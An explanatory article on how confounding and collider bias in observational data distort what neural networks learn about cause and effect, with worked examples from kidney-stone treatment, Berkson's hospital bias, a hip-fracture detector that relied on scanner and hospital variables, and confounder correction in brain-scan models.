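# How confounding and colliders in observational data bias what neural networks learn about cause and effect

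## What a network learns from data that nobody randomised

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training tunes those numbers until the function's outputs come close to the known answers in a set of examples. The examples are usually observational data, which are records of what happened when nobody assigned the causes at random. Doctors chose the treatments, patients chose the hospitals, and volunteers chose whether to take part. A network trained on such records learns which inputs go with which outcomes. That is often enough for a forecast, but it can be quite wrong as an answer to a causal question, which is about what would happen to the outcome if somebody changed the input and left everything else alone.

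Confounders and colliders are two common reasons for the discrepancy. A confounder is a common cause of the input (or a treatment) and the outcome, and it makes the two move together even if neither affects the other. A collider is a common effect of two variables. Even if those variables are unrelated in the population, they can become associated when a model controls for the collider or when somebody selects the data based on its value.

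Bashir, Kebschull and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Inference in Clinical Research*, imagine a large, representative study, repeated over years, which keeps finding that people who own more bookshelves have less gum disease. This happens because people with more money and schooling tend to own more books and see the dentist more often, not because bookshelves protect gums. The bookshelf count is a good input for predicting who has gum disease, but it is useless for deciding whether to hand out bookshelves. A larger sample would only measure the same association more precisely.

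### What squared error converges to

Call the input $X$, the outcome $Y$ and the network's output $f(X)$. A common training objective is squared error, the average of $(Y - f(X))^2$. Take all the units (patients, say) that share one input value $x$, and write $m$ for their average outcome, $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(Y-f(x))^2 \mid X=x] = (m-f(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}(Y \mid X=x).$$

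There is no cross term, because $Y-m$ averages to zero among these units. The variance does not depend on the network, so the only way to lower the error is to move $f(x)$ towards $m$. *Using neural networks for efficient evaluation of high multiplicity scattering amplitudes* (2020) gives much the same derivation for networks that approximate particle-physics calculations, but the derivation does not depend on the physics. If 30 of every 100 patients with a given input have a fracture, the best output is 0.3, whatever the reason for that rate.

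The causal quantity is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)]$, the average outcome if somebody set $X$ to $x$ for everyone. Hardt and Recht's machine-learning textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) uses an invented population to show how this can differ from the average among people observed with $X=x$. Half the people exercise. Among those who do not, one in three is overweight and, independently, one in three develops heart disease; exercise prevents both. Overall, one person in six has heart disease. Among overweight people the rate is one in three, because only people who do not exercise are overweight. But if somebody made everyone overweight without changing their exercise habits, the rate would stay at one in six. A network trained to predict heart disease from weight would converge to one in three for overweight people, which is the correct prediction but twice the rate that the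 intervention would produce.

Hardt and Recht then reverse one arrow, so that being overweight prompts some people to exercise. The rate of heart disease among overweight people is now one in six, and so is the rate after making everyone overweight. Whether an observed rate matches the rate after an intervention depends on how the data came about.

None of this improves with scale. A network's error as a causal estimate is

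$$f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)] = \big(f(x) - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)]\big).$$

More examples and a larger network bring $f(x)$ closer to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$, but they don't change the gap between $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X=x]$ and $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(X=x)]$. That gap is a property of the population, and *From Dependence to Causation* (2016) points out that it can in principle be arbitrarily large. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (Pfeuffer, Rane and colleagues, 2026) shows the problem in simulated images whose contents shared a cause with the outcome. When the network received only the image, its estimate of the image's effect stayed biased as the training set grew, and the bias was larger when the confounder affected the outcome more strongly.

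Xia, Lee and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Causal-Neural Connection* that even a sufficiently expressive network can almost never recover the causal mechanism from observational data alone. They built causal models out of neural networks, with one network per variable plus random noise, and showed that such models can represent any causal system over variables with finitely many values. But for all systems outside a set of measure zero, a model of this kind can match the observational data perfectly and still give wrong answers about interventions. Suppose $T$ and $Y$ are always equal, and each is 1 half the time. A coin might set $T$, which then sets $Y$, or a hidden coin might set both. The observational data would look the same in either case, but setting $T$ to 1 would make $Y$ equal 1 for everyone in the first system and for half the people in the second. Choosing between the two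 systems requires information beyond the data, which in practice is an assumption about which variables influence which.

### Features and treatments

People ask two different causal questions about networks, and the word "bias" covers failures at both.

One question is which properties of the input a predictor relies on. Pfeuffer and colleagues give the example of predicting alcohol misuse from brain scans. Sex is associated with misuse for social reasons, and a network can infer sex from a scan. It then gives any male-looking brain a higher probability of misuse, even if the brain shows no changes related to the disorder. A researcher wants to know whether the output rests on signs of the disorder or on something that accompanied it in these data and may not do so elsewhere. This question doesn't involve intervening on the whole scan.

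A treatment $T$ is the variable whose effect somebody wants to estimate, such as a therapy or an aid programme. The network receives $T$ together with an input $X$ that describes the unit. *Deep Learning of Potential Outcomes* (Koch, Sainburg and colleagues, 2021) reviews the methods. In the simplest, one network $h(X,T)$ learns to predict the outcome. The analyst then runs every unit through it twice, with $T=1$ and with $T=0$, and averages the differences $h(X,1)-h(X,0)$. In the paper's running example, the treatment is attendance at a centre for premature infants, the outcome is later cognitive development, and $X$ holds covariates such as socioeconomic status, which predict both attendance and development.

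A feature that is a nuisance for one question can be essential for another. Koch and colleagues describe research on whether politicians who look competent win more elections. Age confounds the comparison because older faces look more competent and older politicians are more often incumbents. Researchers estimating the effect of looking competent include the photograph so that the network can read age from it, although a network that did this would be a poor judge of competence.

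### Chains, forks and colliders

A causal graph is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly influences, and whose arrows form no loops. Conditioning on a variable means holding it fixed by adjusting for it in the analysis, feeding it to the model, or selecting the sample by its value. Three small patterns are enough to work out what conditioning does in a larger graph.

| Pattern | Drawing | Example | With Z left alone | With Z held fixed |
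|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | X → Z → Y | applicant's gender, choice of department, admission | X and Y associated | association through Z disappears |
| Fork | X ← Z → Y | weight, exercise, heart disease | X and Y associated | association through Z disappears |
| Collider | X → Z ← Y | one disease, hospital admission, another disease | no association through Z | X and Y become associated |

In the chain, $Z$ is a mediator, one of the ways in which $X$ affects $Y$. In the fork, it is a confounder. In both cases, holding $Z$ fixed removes the association between $X$ and $Y$, so the data look the same. But whether $Z$ should be held fixed depends on which it is, because doing so removes a distortion if $Z$ is a confounder, but removes part of the effect being measured if $Z$ is a mediator.

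The chain in the table comes from graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973, which Hardt and Recht discuss. The university admitted about 44% of the men who applied and 35% of the women. Yet four of the six largest departments admitted women at a higher rate than men. Women had applied more often to departments that rejected most of their applicants. If gender influences the choice of department, department lies on the path from gender to admission, and comparing within departments addresses only the narrower question of whether departments treat men and women alike. Hardt and Recht add that the comparison doesn't settle even this question, because the data contain no measure of the applicants' qualifications.

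### Back-door paths and the adjustment formula

A path in a causal graph is any route along the arrows, in either direction. A back-door path runs from treatment to outcome and begins with an arrow pointing into the treatment, as in $T \leftarrow Z \rightarrow Y$. Such a path can carry association but no effect of the treatment, because effects travel only along arrows leading away from the treatment. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* gives Pearl's test for whether a set of variables is safe and sufficient to adjust for: no member of the set is a descendant of the treatment (something the treatment influences, directly or through other variables), and together the members block every back-door path. Conditioning on a confounder or the middle variable of a chain, which means holding it fixed, blocks the path it lies on. A collider already blocks its path unless the analyst conditions on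 it or one of its descendants.

When a set $Z$ passes the test, the adjustment formula turns seeing into setting:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=t)] = \sum_z \mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=t, Z=z]\,P(Z=z).$$

The ordinary average $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid T=t]$ has the same form, but its weights are $P(Z=z \mid T=t)$, the distribution of $Z$ among those who received $t$. Confounding is entirely due to this difference in weights. The average treatment effect is $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=1)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(T=0)]$, the difference in mean outcome between treating everyone and treating no one.

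A well-known set of medical records from 1986 illustrates the formula. It compares open surgery with closed procedures for removing kidney stones.

| | Open surgery succeeded | Closed procedure succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Small stones | 81 of 87 (93%) | 234 of 270 (87%) |
| Large stones | 192 of 263 (73%) | 55 of 80 (69%) |
| All patients | 273 of 350 (78%) | 289 of 350 (83%) |

Open surgery had a higher success rate than the closed procedure for both small and large stones, but a lower one overall. Doctors sent most of the large stones to surgery, and large stones are harder to treat whatever the method. A network given only the treatment would learn the overall rates in the bottom row, 0.78 for surgery and 0.83 for the closed procedure, and would favour the closed procedure. The formula weights the success rate for each stone size by the share of all patients with stones of that size. Of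 the 700 patients, 357 (51%) had small stones and 343 (49%) had large ones, so the estimate for surgery on everyone is $0.51 \times 0.931 + 0.49 \times 0.730 = 0.833$, and for the closed procedure it is $0.51 \times 0.867 + 0.49 \times 0.688 = 0.779$. Adjustment moves surgery from 4.6 percentage points behind to 5.4 points ahead. *Causal Confirmation Measures* weights the same data in the same way and also finds that the order reverses. Reweighting, which counts some patients more than others until treatment and stone size are independent, gives the same figures.

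This assumes that stone size is the only confounder. If surgeons also steered frail patients towards one of the treatments, the figure of 5.4 points would be wrong too, and readers couldn't tell from the table.

The formula also needs a success rate in every cell. If doctors had sent all 343 large stones to surgery, the data would not show how well the closed procedure works on large stones, and any number a network produced for it would be extrapolation. Overlap rules this out by requiring that every kind of unit has some chance of each treatment, so that $0 < P(T=1 \mid X=x) < 1$ for every $x$ that occurs. The probability $P(T=1 \mid X=x)$ is called the propensity score. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) examines both requirements for forecasts that influence the outcome they predict, where the forecast itself is the treatment. If there is no hidden confounder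 and the data are rich enough to determine the answer, the function that minimises squared error is the causal one, so ordinary training gives the right result. But if the forecast is a fixed function of the input, each input occurs with only one forecast. A function that ignores the forecast then fits the data as well as the true mechanism does, and the data cannot distinguish the two.

Rich inputs make overlap harder to satisfy. Two treatment groups may overlap well by age and sex but hardly at all when $X$ is a whole medical record, because a fuller record better predicts which treatment each patient received.

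If a coin decides the treatment, no other variable has an arrow into it, so no back-door path exists, even through confounders nobody has thought of. Bashir and colleagues stress that random assignment balances the groups on average, so the groups in a small trial can still differ by chance, though this matters less as the trial grows. A larger sample therefore brings the estimate closer to the effect in a randomised trial, but not in the bookshelf study.

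### Berkson's hospital

In 1946 Joseph Berkson showed that two conditions can be associated among hospital inpatients even if they are not associated in the general population. In the simplest version, two diseases each affect 10% of a population of 10,000, independently of each other. Then 100 people have both diseases, 900 have only the first, 900 have only the second, and 8,100 have neither. The probability of having the second disease is 10% whether or not a person has the first.

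Now a hospital admits everyone who has at least one of the diseases, and nobody else. Of its 1,900 patients, 1,000 have the first disease, and 100 of those also have the second, which is still 10%. The other 900 all have the second disease, since otherwise they would not have been admitted. A network trained on the hospital's records to predict the second disease from the first would converge to 0.1 for patients with the first disease and 1.0 for those without it. Both probabilities are correct for the inpatients. The first disease gives no protection against the second in this example, but reading the probabilities as biology would imply that it protects strongly.

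Admission is the collider, and selecting only admitted patients conditions on it. This happens even though nobody adjusted for anything and the network never received admission as an input (it could not have learned anything from it, as every record has the same value). A less strict admission rule would weaken the false association but still leave it badly misleading. If one in ten of the 8,100 people with neither disease also comes in, perhaps with a broken leg, the share of admitted patients without the first disease who have the second drops from 100% to 53% (900 of 1,710), while the share among those with the first disease stays at 10%.

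Weiskopf, Dorr and colleagues (2023), in *Healthcare utilization is a collider*, give a more realistic example using two joint diseases, gout and rheumatoid arthritis, which they assume to be unrelated. Across 10,000 randomly chosen patient charts, the risk ratio is 1.0, so people with gout are exactly as likely to have rheumatoid arthritis as people without it. Among the 1,427 patients who attended the rheumatology clinic, the ratio is 0.11. A random sample of 1,427 charts would probably not have shown this association, so the problem is almost entirely how the patients were selected rather than how few there were. Weiskopf and colleagues consider selection on a common effect of the exposure and the outcome a fatal flaw that no later adjustment can repair. In the strict version of the hospital, adjustment fails because the 8,100 people whose data would correct the estimate have no records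 there.

Randomising the treatment does not prevent this bias, because it removes the arrows into the treatment but not the arrow from the treatment to this kind of collider.

*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that a confounder can cause bias if the analyst does not condition on it, whereas a collider can cause bias if the analyst does. Adjusting for every recorded variable can therefore introduce bias, even when all of those variables precede the treatment. Gorbach, de Luna and colleagues (2025), in *Complementary strengths of the Neyman-Rubin and graphical causal frameworks*, give an example in which one hidden variable influences the treatment, another influences the outcome, and both influence a recorded variable $C$. The only back-door path runs through $C$, where two arrows meet, so it is closed and the raw comparison is correct. In their numerical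 case the average treatment effect is 0.16 in size, but adjusting for $C$ opens the path and shrinks the estimate to 0.06. They describe this as an extreme situation, and cite simulations suggesting that the bias is seldom serious unless the dependencies are strong and non-linear. That is less reassuring for someone fitting a network than for an analyst fitting a linear model to a short table, because people choose networks to pick up such dependencies.

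### Why an image is not a table

So far each variable has been a column that an analyst could include or leave out. Images, sound recordings and texts have no such columns. A chest scan mixes information about the patient's age, sex, build and illness with traces of the machine that made it. Feeding the scan to a network means conditioning on all of these to the extent that the pixels reveal them, and there is no obvious way to include the severity of the illness while leaving out the rest.

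Schulte, Rügamer and Nagler (2025), in *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations*, consider cases where the confounder is only available in an image. For example, doctors see the size of a kidney stone or the extent of a fracture on a scan and choose the treatment accordingly, and the same property affects recovery. The scan then takes the place of the confounder $Z$ in the adjustment formula. In practice, the analyst usually passes the scan through a network trained earlier on other data and adjusts for the resulting representation, the list of numbers computed in one of the network's hidden layers. Schulte and colleagues require, at a minimum, that adjusting for the representation give the same average outcomes under each treatment as adjusting for the full image would. A representation that has discarded stone size does not meet this requirement, even if it is useful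 for other tasks.

Conditioning on a noisy measurement of a confounder only partly blocks the back-door path. Suppose a network classifies stone size from the scan with 80% accuracy, regardless of treatment group or outcome. Rerunning the kidney-stone calculation with the network's classification in place of the true size gives success rates of 79.6% for surgery and 81.2% for the closed procedure. The gap narrows from 4.6 points to 1.7 but still wrongly favours the closed procedure.

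A network may also be given variables that ought to stay out of the analysis. Koch and colleagues describe a study of whether the gender that Reddit users report affects how many votes their posts receive. Gender may also influence tone and choice of topic, which makes the text a mediator. If the network is given the text, it estimates only the direct effect of reported gender and leaves out the effect that works through what people write. The researcher may want the direct effect, but it differs from the total effect.

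Koch and colleagues warn against including colliders in the conditioning set. An analyst working with a table can delete a collider's column, but in an image the collider may not appear as a separate variable. Conditioning on a descendant of a collider also makes the collider's causes associated, and pixels are descendants of whatever they depict. Weiskopf and colleagues give an example outside imaging. Requiring that a joint-fluid test confirm each gout diagnosis selects mostly clinic patients, since rheumatologists perform most of those tests, and the false protective effect of gout returns even though the analysis doesn't condition on clinic attendance directly. A scan can bias a network in the same way, for instance when a visible property of a tumour is the common effect of two other variables. Withholding the scan would avoid this bias, but the network would lose the confounders that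 only the scan records.

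## Hip radiographs: a fracture detector that relied on patient and hospital variables

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019), Badgeley, Zech and colleagues measured how much a fracture detector relied on information in radiographs about the patient and the machine, rather than on the broken bone. They collected 23,602 hip radiographs, taken from 2008 to 2016, from 9,024 patients of the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. A program that processed the radiologists' notes labeled about 3% of the radiographs as showing a fracture.

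Each radiograph came with 19 other variables. Five described the patient: sex, age, body mass index, pain and any recent fall. The other 14 described the process of care, including the department, the scanner model, the technician and whether the order had priority.

The detector was simple even for its time, because the researchers wanted to compare many models rather than build the best one. They shrank each radiograph to 299 by 299 pixels and passed it through Inception-v3, a network already trained to recognise objects in everyday photographs. They took 2,048 numbers from its last hidden layer, compressed them to ten, and fitted a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) to predict fracture. Only the regression was trained to detect fractures, using 17,587 radiographs, of which 572 showed one.

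### AUC, and what else the image revealed

The usual score for such a detector is the AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It has a simple meaning. Draw one radiograph with a fracture and one without, both at random, and let $s_+$ and $s_-$ be the detector's outputs for them. Then

$$\mathrm{AUC} = P(s_+ > s_-) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_+ = s_-).$$

An AUC of 1 means that every radiograph with a fracture scores higher than every radiograph without one, and guessing gives 0.5. The New York test set had 207 radiographs with fractures and 5,763 without, which makes about 1.2 million pairs of one with and one without. The detector ranked 78% of these pairs correctly, for an AUC of 0.78. The AUC doesn't depend on how common fractures are, but it does depend on which radiographs without fractures are used for comparison.

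Badgeley and colleagues used the same method to predict each of the 19 other variables from the image, and it beat chance on all of them. The AUC was 1.00 for distinguishing the two most common scanner models, 0.98 for the manufacturer and 0.79 for the priority of the order. The scanner model was also the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers that the regression received, so the compressed image reflected the equipment to a considerable degree.

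Fifteen of the 19 variables were associated with fracture across the whole dataset. A model given only hospital variables predicted fracture with an AUC of 0.89, and adding the image did not improve its performance.

### How a scanner comes to predict a fracture

Information about a fracture can reach the image along two routes:

$$\text{fracture} \rightarrow \text{image}$$

$$\text{fracture} \leftarrow \text{patient's state} \rightarrow \text{department and urgency} \rightarrow \text{scanner} \rightarrow \text{image}$$

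A frail person who has just fallen is more likely to have a broken hip and more likely to arrive at the emergency department, where a doctor orders an urgent image on that department's scanner. The patient's state therefore confounds the relationship between scanner and fracture, so the scanner predicts fractures without causing them. When Badgeley and colleagues compared patients with similar symptoms as well as similar age and sex, the odds of fracture on the two most common scanners evened out, as one would expect if triage sends different patients to different scanners.

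A fracture probably also makes the order more urgent by causing symptoms. Urgency adds little information for a radiologist, since the doctor who ordered the image already knows the symptoms.

### Matching the test set

A detector whose features reveal the scanner need not use the scanner to predict fractures. To find out whether this one did, Badgeley and colleagues left the trained detector alone and changed the images they tested it on:

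1. They kept the test radiographs that showed a fracture.
2. They computed how much each fracture patient differed from each non-fracture patient, using Gower's measure, which averages the differences over all the chosen variables and can mix numbers with categories.
3. For each fracture they picked the most similar non-fracture, and did not use that one again.
4. They computed the AUC on the resulting set, half of which showed fractures.

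An invented example shows why matching exposes a shortcut. Suppose 80% of fractures but only 30% of non-fractures come from scanner A, and a detector gives every image from A the same high score and every other image the same low score. Given one fracture and one non-fracture, it ranks them correctly when only the fracture comes from A ($0.8 \times 0.7 = 0.56$) and ties when both or neither come from A ($0.8 \times 0.3 + 0.2 \times 0.7 = 0.38$). Ties count half, so its AUC is $0.56 + 0.19 = 0.75$. After matching on the scanner, 80% of the non-fractures also come from A, and the AUC falls to 0.50. A detector that used only the appearance of the bone, and worked equally well on both scanners, would keep its AUC.

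In a preprint with the same title, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2018) also reported how many images of each kind the detector flagged at the best threshold for each test set. That threshold was always a predicted risk of about 3%.

| Test set | AUC (95% interval) | Fractures flagged | Non-fractures flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All test images | 0.78 (0.74–0.81) | 74% | 26% |
| Non-fractures drawn at random | 0.77 (0.73–0.82) | 75% | 23% |
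| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 (0.71–0.81) | 78% | 34% |
| Matched on all five patient variables | 0.67 (0.62–0.72) | 75% | 45% |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 0.52 (0.46–0.58) | 74% | 63% |

The detector flagged about three quarters of the fractures in every set, but the share of non-fractures it flagged changed. It flagged most of them when they came from patients who resembled the fracture patients and had gone through the same departments and machines. The second row rules out the smaller sample as the reason. The third row shows that an audit matching only on age and sex would have missed the problem.

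Badgeley and colleagues thought that a detector's reliance on patient and hospital variables doesn't matter if the detector works alone and its forecasts are right. But a radiologist who combines the detector's score with the patient's history may count the same evidence twice. They simulated this with naive Bayes, a method that combines pieces of evidence as if they were independent. Combining the image score with the patient variables gave an AUC of 0.84, against 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. This loss is small, but moving the detector to a hospital that assigns its scanners differently could reduce its performance much more.

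### The Adelaide detector

A detector trained on confounded data does not always rely on the confounders. *Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) reported an AUC of 0.994 for a detector trained on a decade of radiographs from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. Badgeley and colleagues applied the same matching to this detector's outputs, and its AUC was 0.99 whether the non-fractures were drawn at random or fully matched.

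The "fully matched" test balanced fewer variables in Adelaide than in New York, because the Adelaide data had fewer. Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022) note in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* that their records did not include the exact scanner models, so the test could not balance scanner model, which may have been the most revealing variable in New York. Still, scanner traces alone seem unlikely to produce 0.99, since the whole set of hospital variables in New York reached only 0.89. The detector also kept an AUC of 0.980 on 81 radiographs from Stanford, where a shortcut specific to Adelaide's equipment would probably have failed.

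Several things could explain the difference between the two detectors:

- **Resolution.** Gale and colleagues first trained a small network to find the neck of the femur, then cropped the image to that region at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. This kept fine detail and cut away the edges of the film, where marks unrelated to the patient's anatomy often sit.
- **Features.** Their network learned from radiographs from the start, whereas the New York regression had to work with ten numbers from a network trained on photographs.
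- **Examples.** Oakden-Rayner and colleagues count 4,861 fractures among the Adelaide development images, more than eight times the 572 in New York.
- **Labels.** A radiologist rechecked the doubtful Adelaide cases until label accuracy exceeded 99.9%. The New York labels came from a program reading notes, and some of those fractures may not have been visible on every image that carried the label.

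Nobody tested the differences between the two studies one at a time. Gale and colleagues tried pretrained networks on shrunken images, and the networks scored 0.035 lower, at roughly 0.96. If the drop would be similar in New York, low resolution and pretraining explain only a small part of the gap between 0.78 and 0.99. The ten-number compression, the labels and the scarcity of fractures seem like better candidates to measure next, though the two hospitals also differed in their patients.

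The Adelaide detector passed the matching test but was still not ready for use. At the threshold chosen in Adelaide, its sensitivity (the share of fractures it caught) fell from 95.5% to 75% at Stanford. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues had to lower the threshold from 0.62 to 0.0001 to restore the sensitivity. Such a shift in the scores does not affect AUC, which depends only on their order. The detector was also wrong on half of the few cases with abnormal bones, such as those affected by Paget's disease, compared with 2.5% of cases overall.

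### What a fall to chance shows

Badgeley and colleagues concluded that their detector predicted fracture indirectly, through the associated variables. The result supports this, although the interval extends to an AUC of 0.58, which would mean a slight ability to detect fractures directly. However, at least part of the drop in AUC may have occurred because matching selects harder negatives. An old person who has fallen and whose doctor orders an urgent image may have thin, worn or previously broken bones, which can look more like a fracture than a younger outpatient's hip does. Even a detector that used only the appearance of bone would lose some accuracy on such patients.

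The problem is worse if a matched variable is partly an effect of the fracture, as urgency probably is. The patients without fractures who match best are then those whom doctors most strongly suspected of having one. Epidemiologists worry about a related problem called overmatching, which *Methodological issues of confounding in analytical epidemiologic studies* describes as matching on factors closely tied to the exposure under study.

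The size of the drop helps to separate the explanations. The fall from 0.78 to 0.67 could come from harder negatives, a shortcut or both. A fall to 0.52 is much more difficult to explain by harder negatives alone, because a detector that could recognise a broken hip should still rank many obvious breaks above intact bones. This detector, with its ten numbers, had failed to extract a usable sign of fracture from the radiographs, though they may still have contained one.

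The figure of 0.78 is a better estimate than 0.52 of how well the detector would perform in the hospital it came from. Janes and Pepe, in *Matching in studies of classification accuracy*, showed that accuracy measured on matched samples can be biased unless the analyst adjusts for the matching variables. Rentroia-Pacheco, Bellomo and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted metrics are required when evaluating the performance of prediction models*, give an example with a breast-cancer risk model. Its C-index, a measure similar to the AUC but for events over time, was 0.65 in a full cohort and 0.61 in samples that kept the cases and only some of the other women. Matching made the bias larger, and weighting each woman by the inverse of her chance of selection removed it.

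Inclusion in the matched test set is a collider because it depends on both the fracture and the matched variables. Unlike admission to Berkson's hospital, this selection is deliberate. It creates an association between fracture and the matched variables that cancels the one already in the hospital's data, but this works only for recorded variables.

### The same test on newer models

The New York detector is now outdated, but *Who Is the Surgeon Now*, a review of AI in orthopaedics, still treats it as the standard example of a hidden shortcut. Recent audits have applied matching to stronger models, with less dramatic results.

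Wang, Zhang and Oberst (2025), in *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context*, replaced the list of hospital variables with a single number, the predicted probability of a finding. They trained classifiers to predict each finding on a chest radiograph from the patient's earlier discharge summaries alone, then paired positive and negative images with nearly equal predicted probabilities. The image model's AUC fell for all 13 findings, including from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax (air around the lung) and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion (fluid around it). Both AUCs remained well above the 0.5 expected by chance.

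Wang and colleagues also reweighted the test images so that the finding no longer depended on the patient's history. This kept the overall mix of high-risk and low-risk patients, whereas matching had filled the negative group with high-risk patients. Performance fell less than it had under matching, and the drop was statistically significant for only six findings. This suggests that much of the drop under matching came from negatives that were harder to classify, which Wang and colleagues say they cannot rule out. *Beyond Calibration* (Raythatha, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports a strong effect of this kind in scans of abdominal injuries. Large pretrained models looking for bowel injury lost about 50 percentage points of specificity (the share of negatives they correctly cleared) when the negative patients had injuries to other organs.

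Sharma (2026), in *Shortcut or Overlap?*, designed a test to distinguish shortcuts from real biology in six pretrained models for retinal photographs and chest radiographs. Sharma removed the directions in each model's representation that roughly correspond to age and sex, refitted a simple disease classifier and measured how much its AUC fell. Sharma then repeated this on pairs of sick and healthy patients of similar age and, where the data allowed, the same sex. The loss in AUC should persist after matching if ageing and the disease change the image in the same way, but disappear if the classifier only relied on sick patients being older.

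After matching, the drop in AUC from removing age and sex vanished, to within the 0.005 that the test could detect. On PAPILA, a small glaucoma dataset, the drop had been as large as 0.09 before matching. The classifiers still reached AUCs of 0.72 to 0.80 on the matched eyes, so they had learned real signs of glaucoma as well as a shortcut. Sharma also found that the amount of information about age in a model's features did not predict how much its diagnoses depended on age. On PAPILA, the model whose features were least predictive of age lost the most AUC when Sharma removed age and sex. Similarly, the perfect score for predicting scanner model in New York was a reason to suspect that the fracture detector relied on such variables, but only the matched test showed that it did.

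Further training can make a model rely more on a shortcut without changing its AUC. When Sharma trained one of the retinal models further on PAPILA, its AUC stayed near 0.83, but the correlation between its glaucoma score and age among healthy eyes rose from 0.26 to almost 0.5.

Sharma did not match on hospital or device, although matching on such variables was what finally reduced the New York detector to chance performance. *Auditing Liver Fibrosis Staging under Scanner Shift* (2026) addresses that gap differently, by holding out each scanner in turn and testing the model on images from a scanner it was not trained on.

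## Brain scans: adjusting for confounders that were recorded

Matching exposed the New York fracture detector's shortcut but didn't fix the detector. When the training data include the confounder, an analyst can try to train a network that does not rely on it. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this for brain scans but disagree about what the corrected network should output.

One such task is predicting alcohol misuse, where a network can rely on signs of the person's sex. *Structural differences in adolescent brains can predict alcohol misuse* (2022) names a second confounder, the site that recruited each person.

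### What a network absorbs from a missing variable

Let $X$ be the scan, $Z$ the recorded confounder and $Y$ the outcome. Pfeuffer and colleagues assume that the contributions of $X$ and $Z$ add up:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] = b + f(X) + h(Z).$$

$f(X)$ is the direct effect of the scan, which is how the expected outcome varies with the scan among people with the same $Z$. Likewise, $h(Z)$ is the direct effect of the confounder. Both effects average to zero over the population. The model has no interactions, so a given brain feature changes the expected outcome by the same amount for men and women.

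A network that receives only the scan converges to $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X]$. To find out what that is, average the equation over everyone who shares a scan:

$$\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid X, Z] \,\big|\, X\big] = b + f(X) + \mathbb{E}[h(Z) \mid X].$$

The last term, which econometricians call omitted variable bias, is the network's best estimate, from the scan, of the missing variable's contribution. Suppose that among people with identical brains, misuse is 20 percentage points more common in men, so $h$ is $+10$ for men and $-10$ for women. The network then adds $0.95 \times 10 - 0.05 \times 10 = 9$ points to its prediction for a scan that is 95% likely to be a man's. The bias disappears if sex has no direct effect on misuse, or if sex can't be predicted from the scan.

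For an example with exact numbers, let $Z$ and $N$ be independent normal variables with variance 1, and let

$$X = Z + N, \qquad Y = X + 2Z.$$

The direct effect of $X$ has a slope of 1. Half of the variance of $X$ comes from $Z$, so $\mathbb{E}[Z \mid X] = X/2$. A network given only $X$ therefore converges to $X + 2 \cdot X/2 = 2X$, which has twice the correct slope.

The direct effect has two parts. If $Z$ influences $X$, some of the variation in $f(X)$ comes from $Z$. Pfeuffer and colleagues call this the mediated part, $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid Z]$, and the rest is the residual effect. In the example, the mediated part is $Z$ and the residual effect is $X - Z$, which equals $N$. Someone studying how brain anatomy relates to drinking may want the whole direct effect, including anatomical differences due to sex, while someone concerned with fairness may want only the residual. Pfeuffer and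 colleagues define all these effects statistically, so interpreting them causally also requires that $Z$ influences $X$ and that no other confounder is missing.

### Training against a second network

Zhao, Adeli and Pohl (2020), in *Training confounder-free deep learning models for medical applications*, tried to stop the network from encoding the confounder at all. They attached a small second network to the main network's hidden-layer features and trained the two in opposition. Each round of training had three steps:

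1. The main network updates its features and its classifier to predict the diagnosis better.
2. The features stay fixed while the second network learns to predict the confounder from them.
3. The second network stays fixed while the main network changes its features to make that prediction worse.

Their first dataset had brain scans of 122 people with HIV and 223 without. The patients were older on average, so an ordinary network could use signs of ageing to predict HIV. But HIV also accelerates brain ageing, so removing all information about age from the features across the whole sample would also remove real signs of the disease. Zhao and colleagues therefore trained the second network only on people without HIV, where differences in apparent age reflect normal ageing.

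The researchers tested both networks on patients and controls of similar age. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracy on patients and the accuracy on controls, was 68.4% for the ordinary network and 74.2% for the corrected one. The ordinary network correctly identified 36% of younger patients, and the corrected one identified 63%. The researchers also trained a new network to predict the controls' age from the features. Its predictions correlated with true age at 0.95 for the ordinary features and 0.12 for the corrected ones.

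Their next experiment predicted sex from the brain scans of 674 adolescents, and the choice of people for the second network mattered a great deal. Girls tend to be further into puberty than boys of the same age, so pubertal stage was the confounder.

| Second network trained on | Balanced accuracy, matched for puberty |
|---|---|
| No second network | 87.3% |
| Everyone | 83.3% |
| Girls only | 84.3% |
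| Boys only | 88.5% |

Training it on everyone did more harm than good. Training on boys worked better than training on girls, which Zhao and colleagues attribute to the boys covering the full range of pubertal stages, while few girls were in the early stages. Accuracy rose only slightly overall, but for children in early puberty it rose from 79.5% to 87.8%.

### Regressing the confounder out afterwards

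An older approach is to regress each feature on the confounder and subtract the predicted value. *How to remove or control confounds in predictive models* (Chyzhyk, Varoquaux and colleagues, 2022) describes this for brain imaging, where patients often move more in the scanner than healthy volunteers, so a supposed sign of disease may be a measure of head motion. The analyst must fit the regression only to the training data, because fitting it to the training and test data together lets information leak between them. A very flexible regression can also remove real signal, because it fits some of the features' variation by chance.

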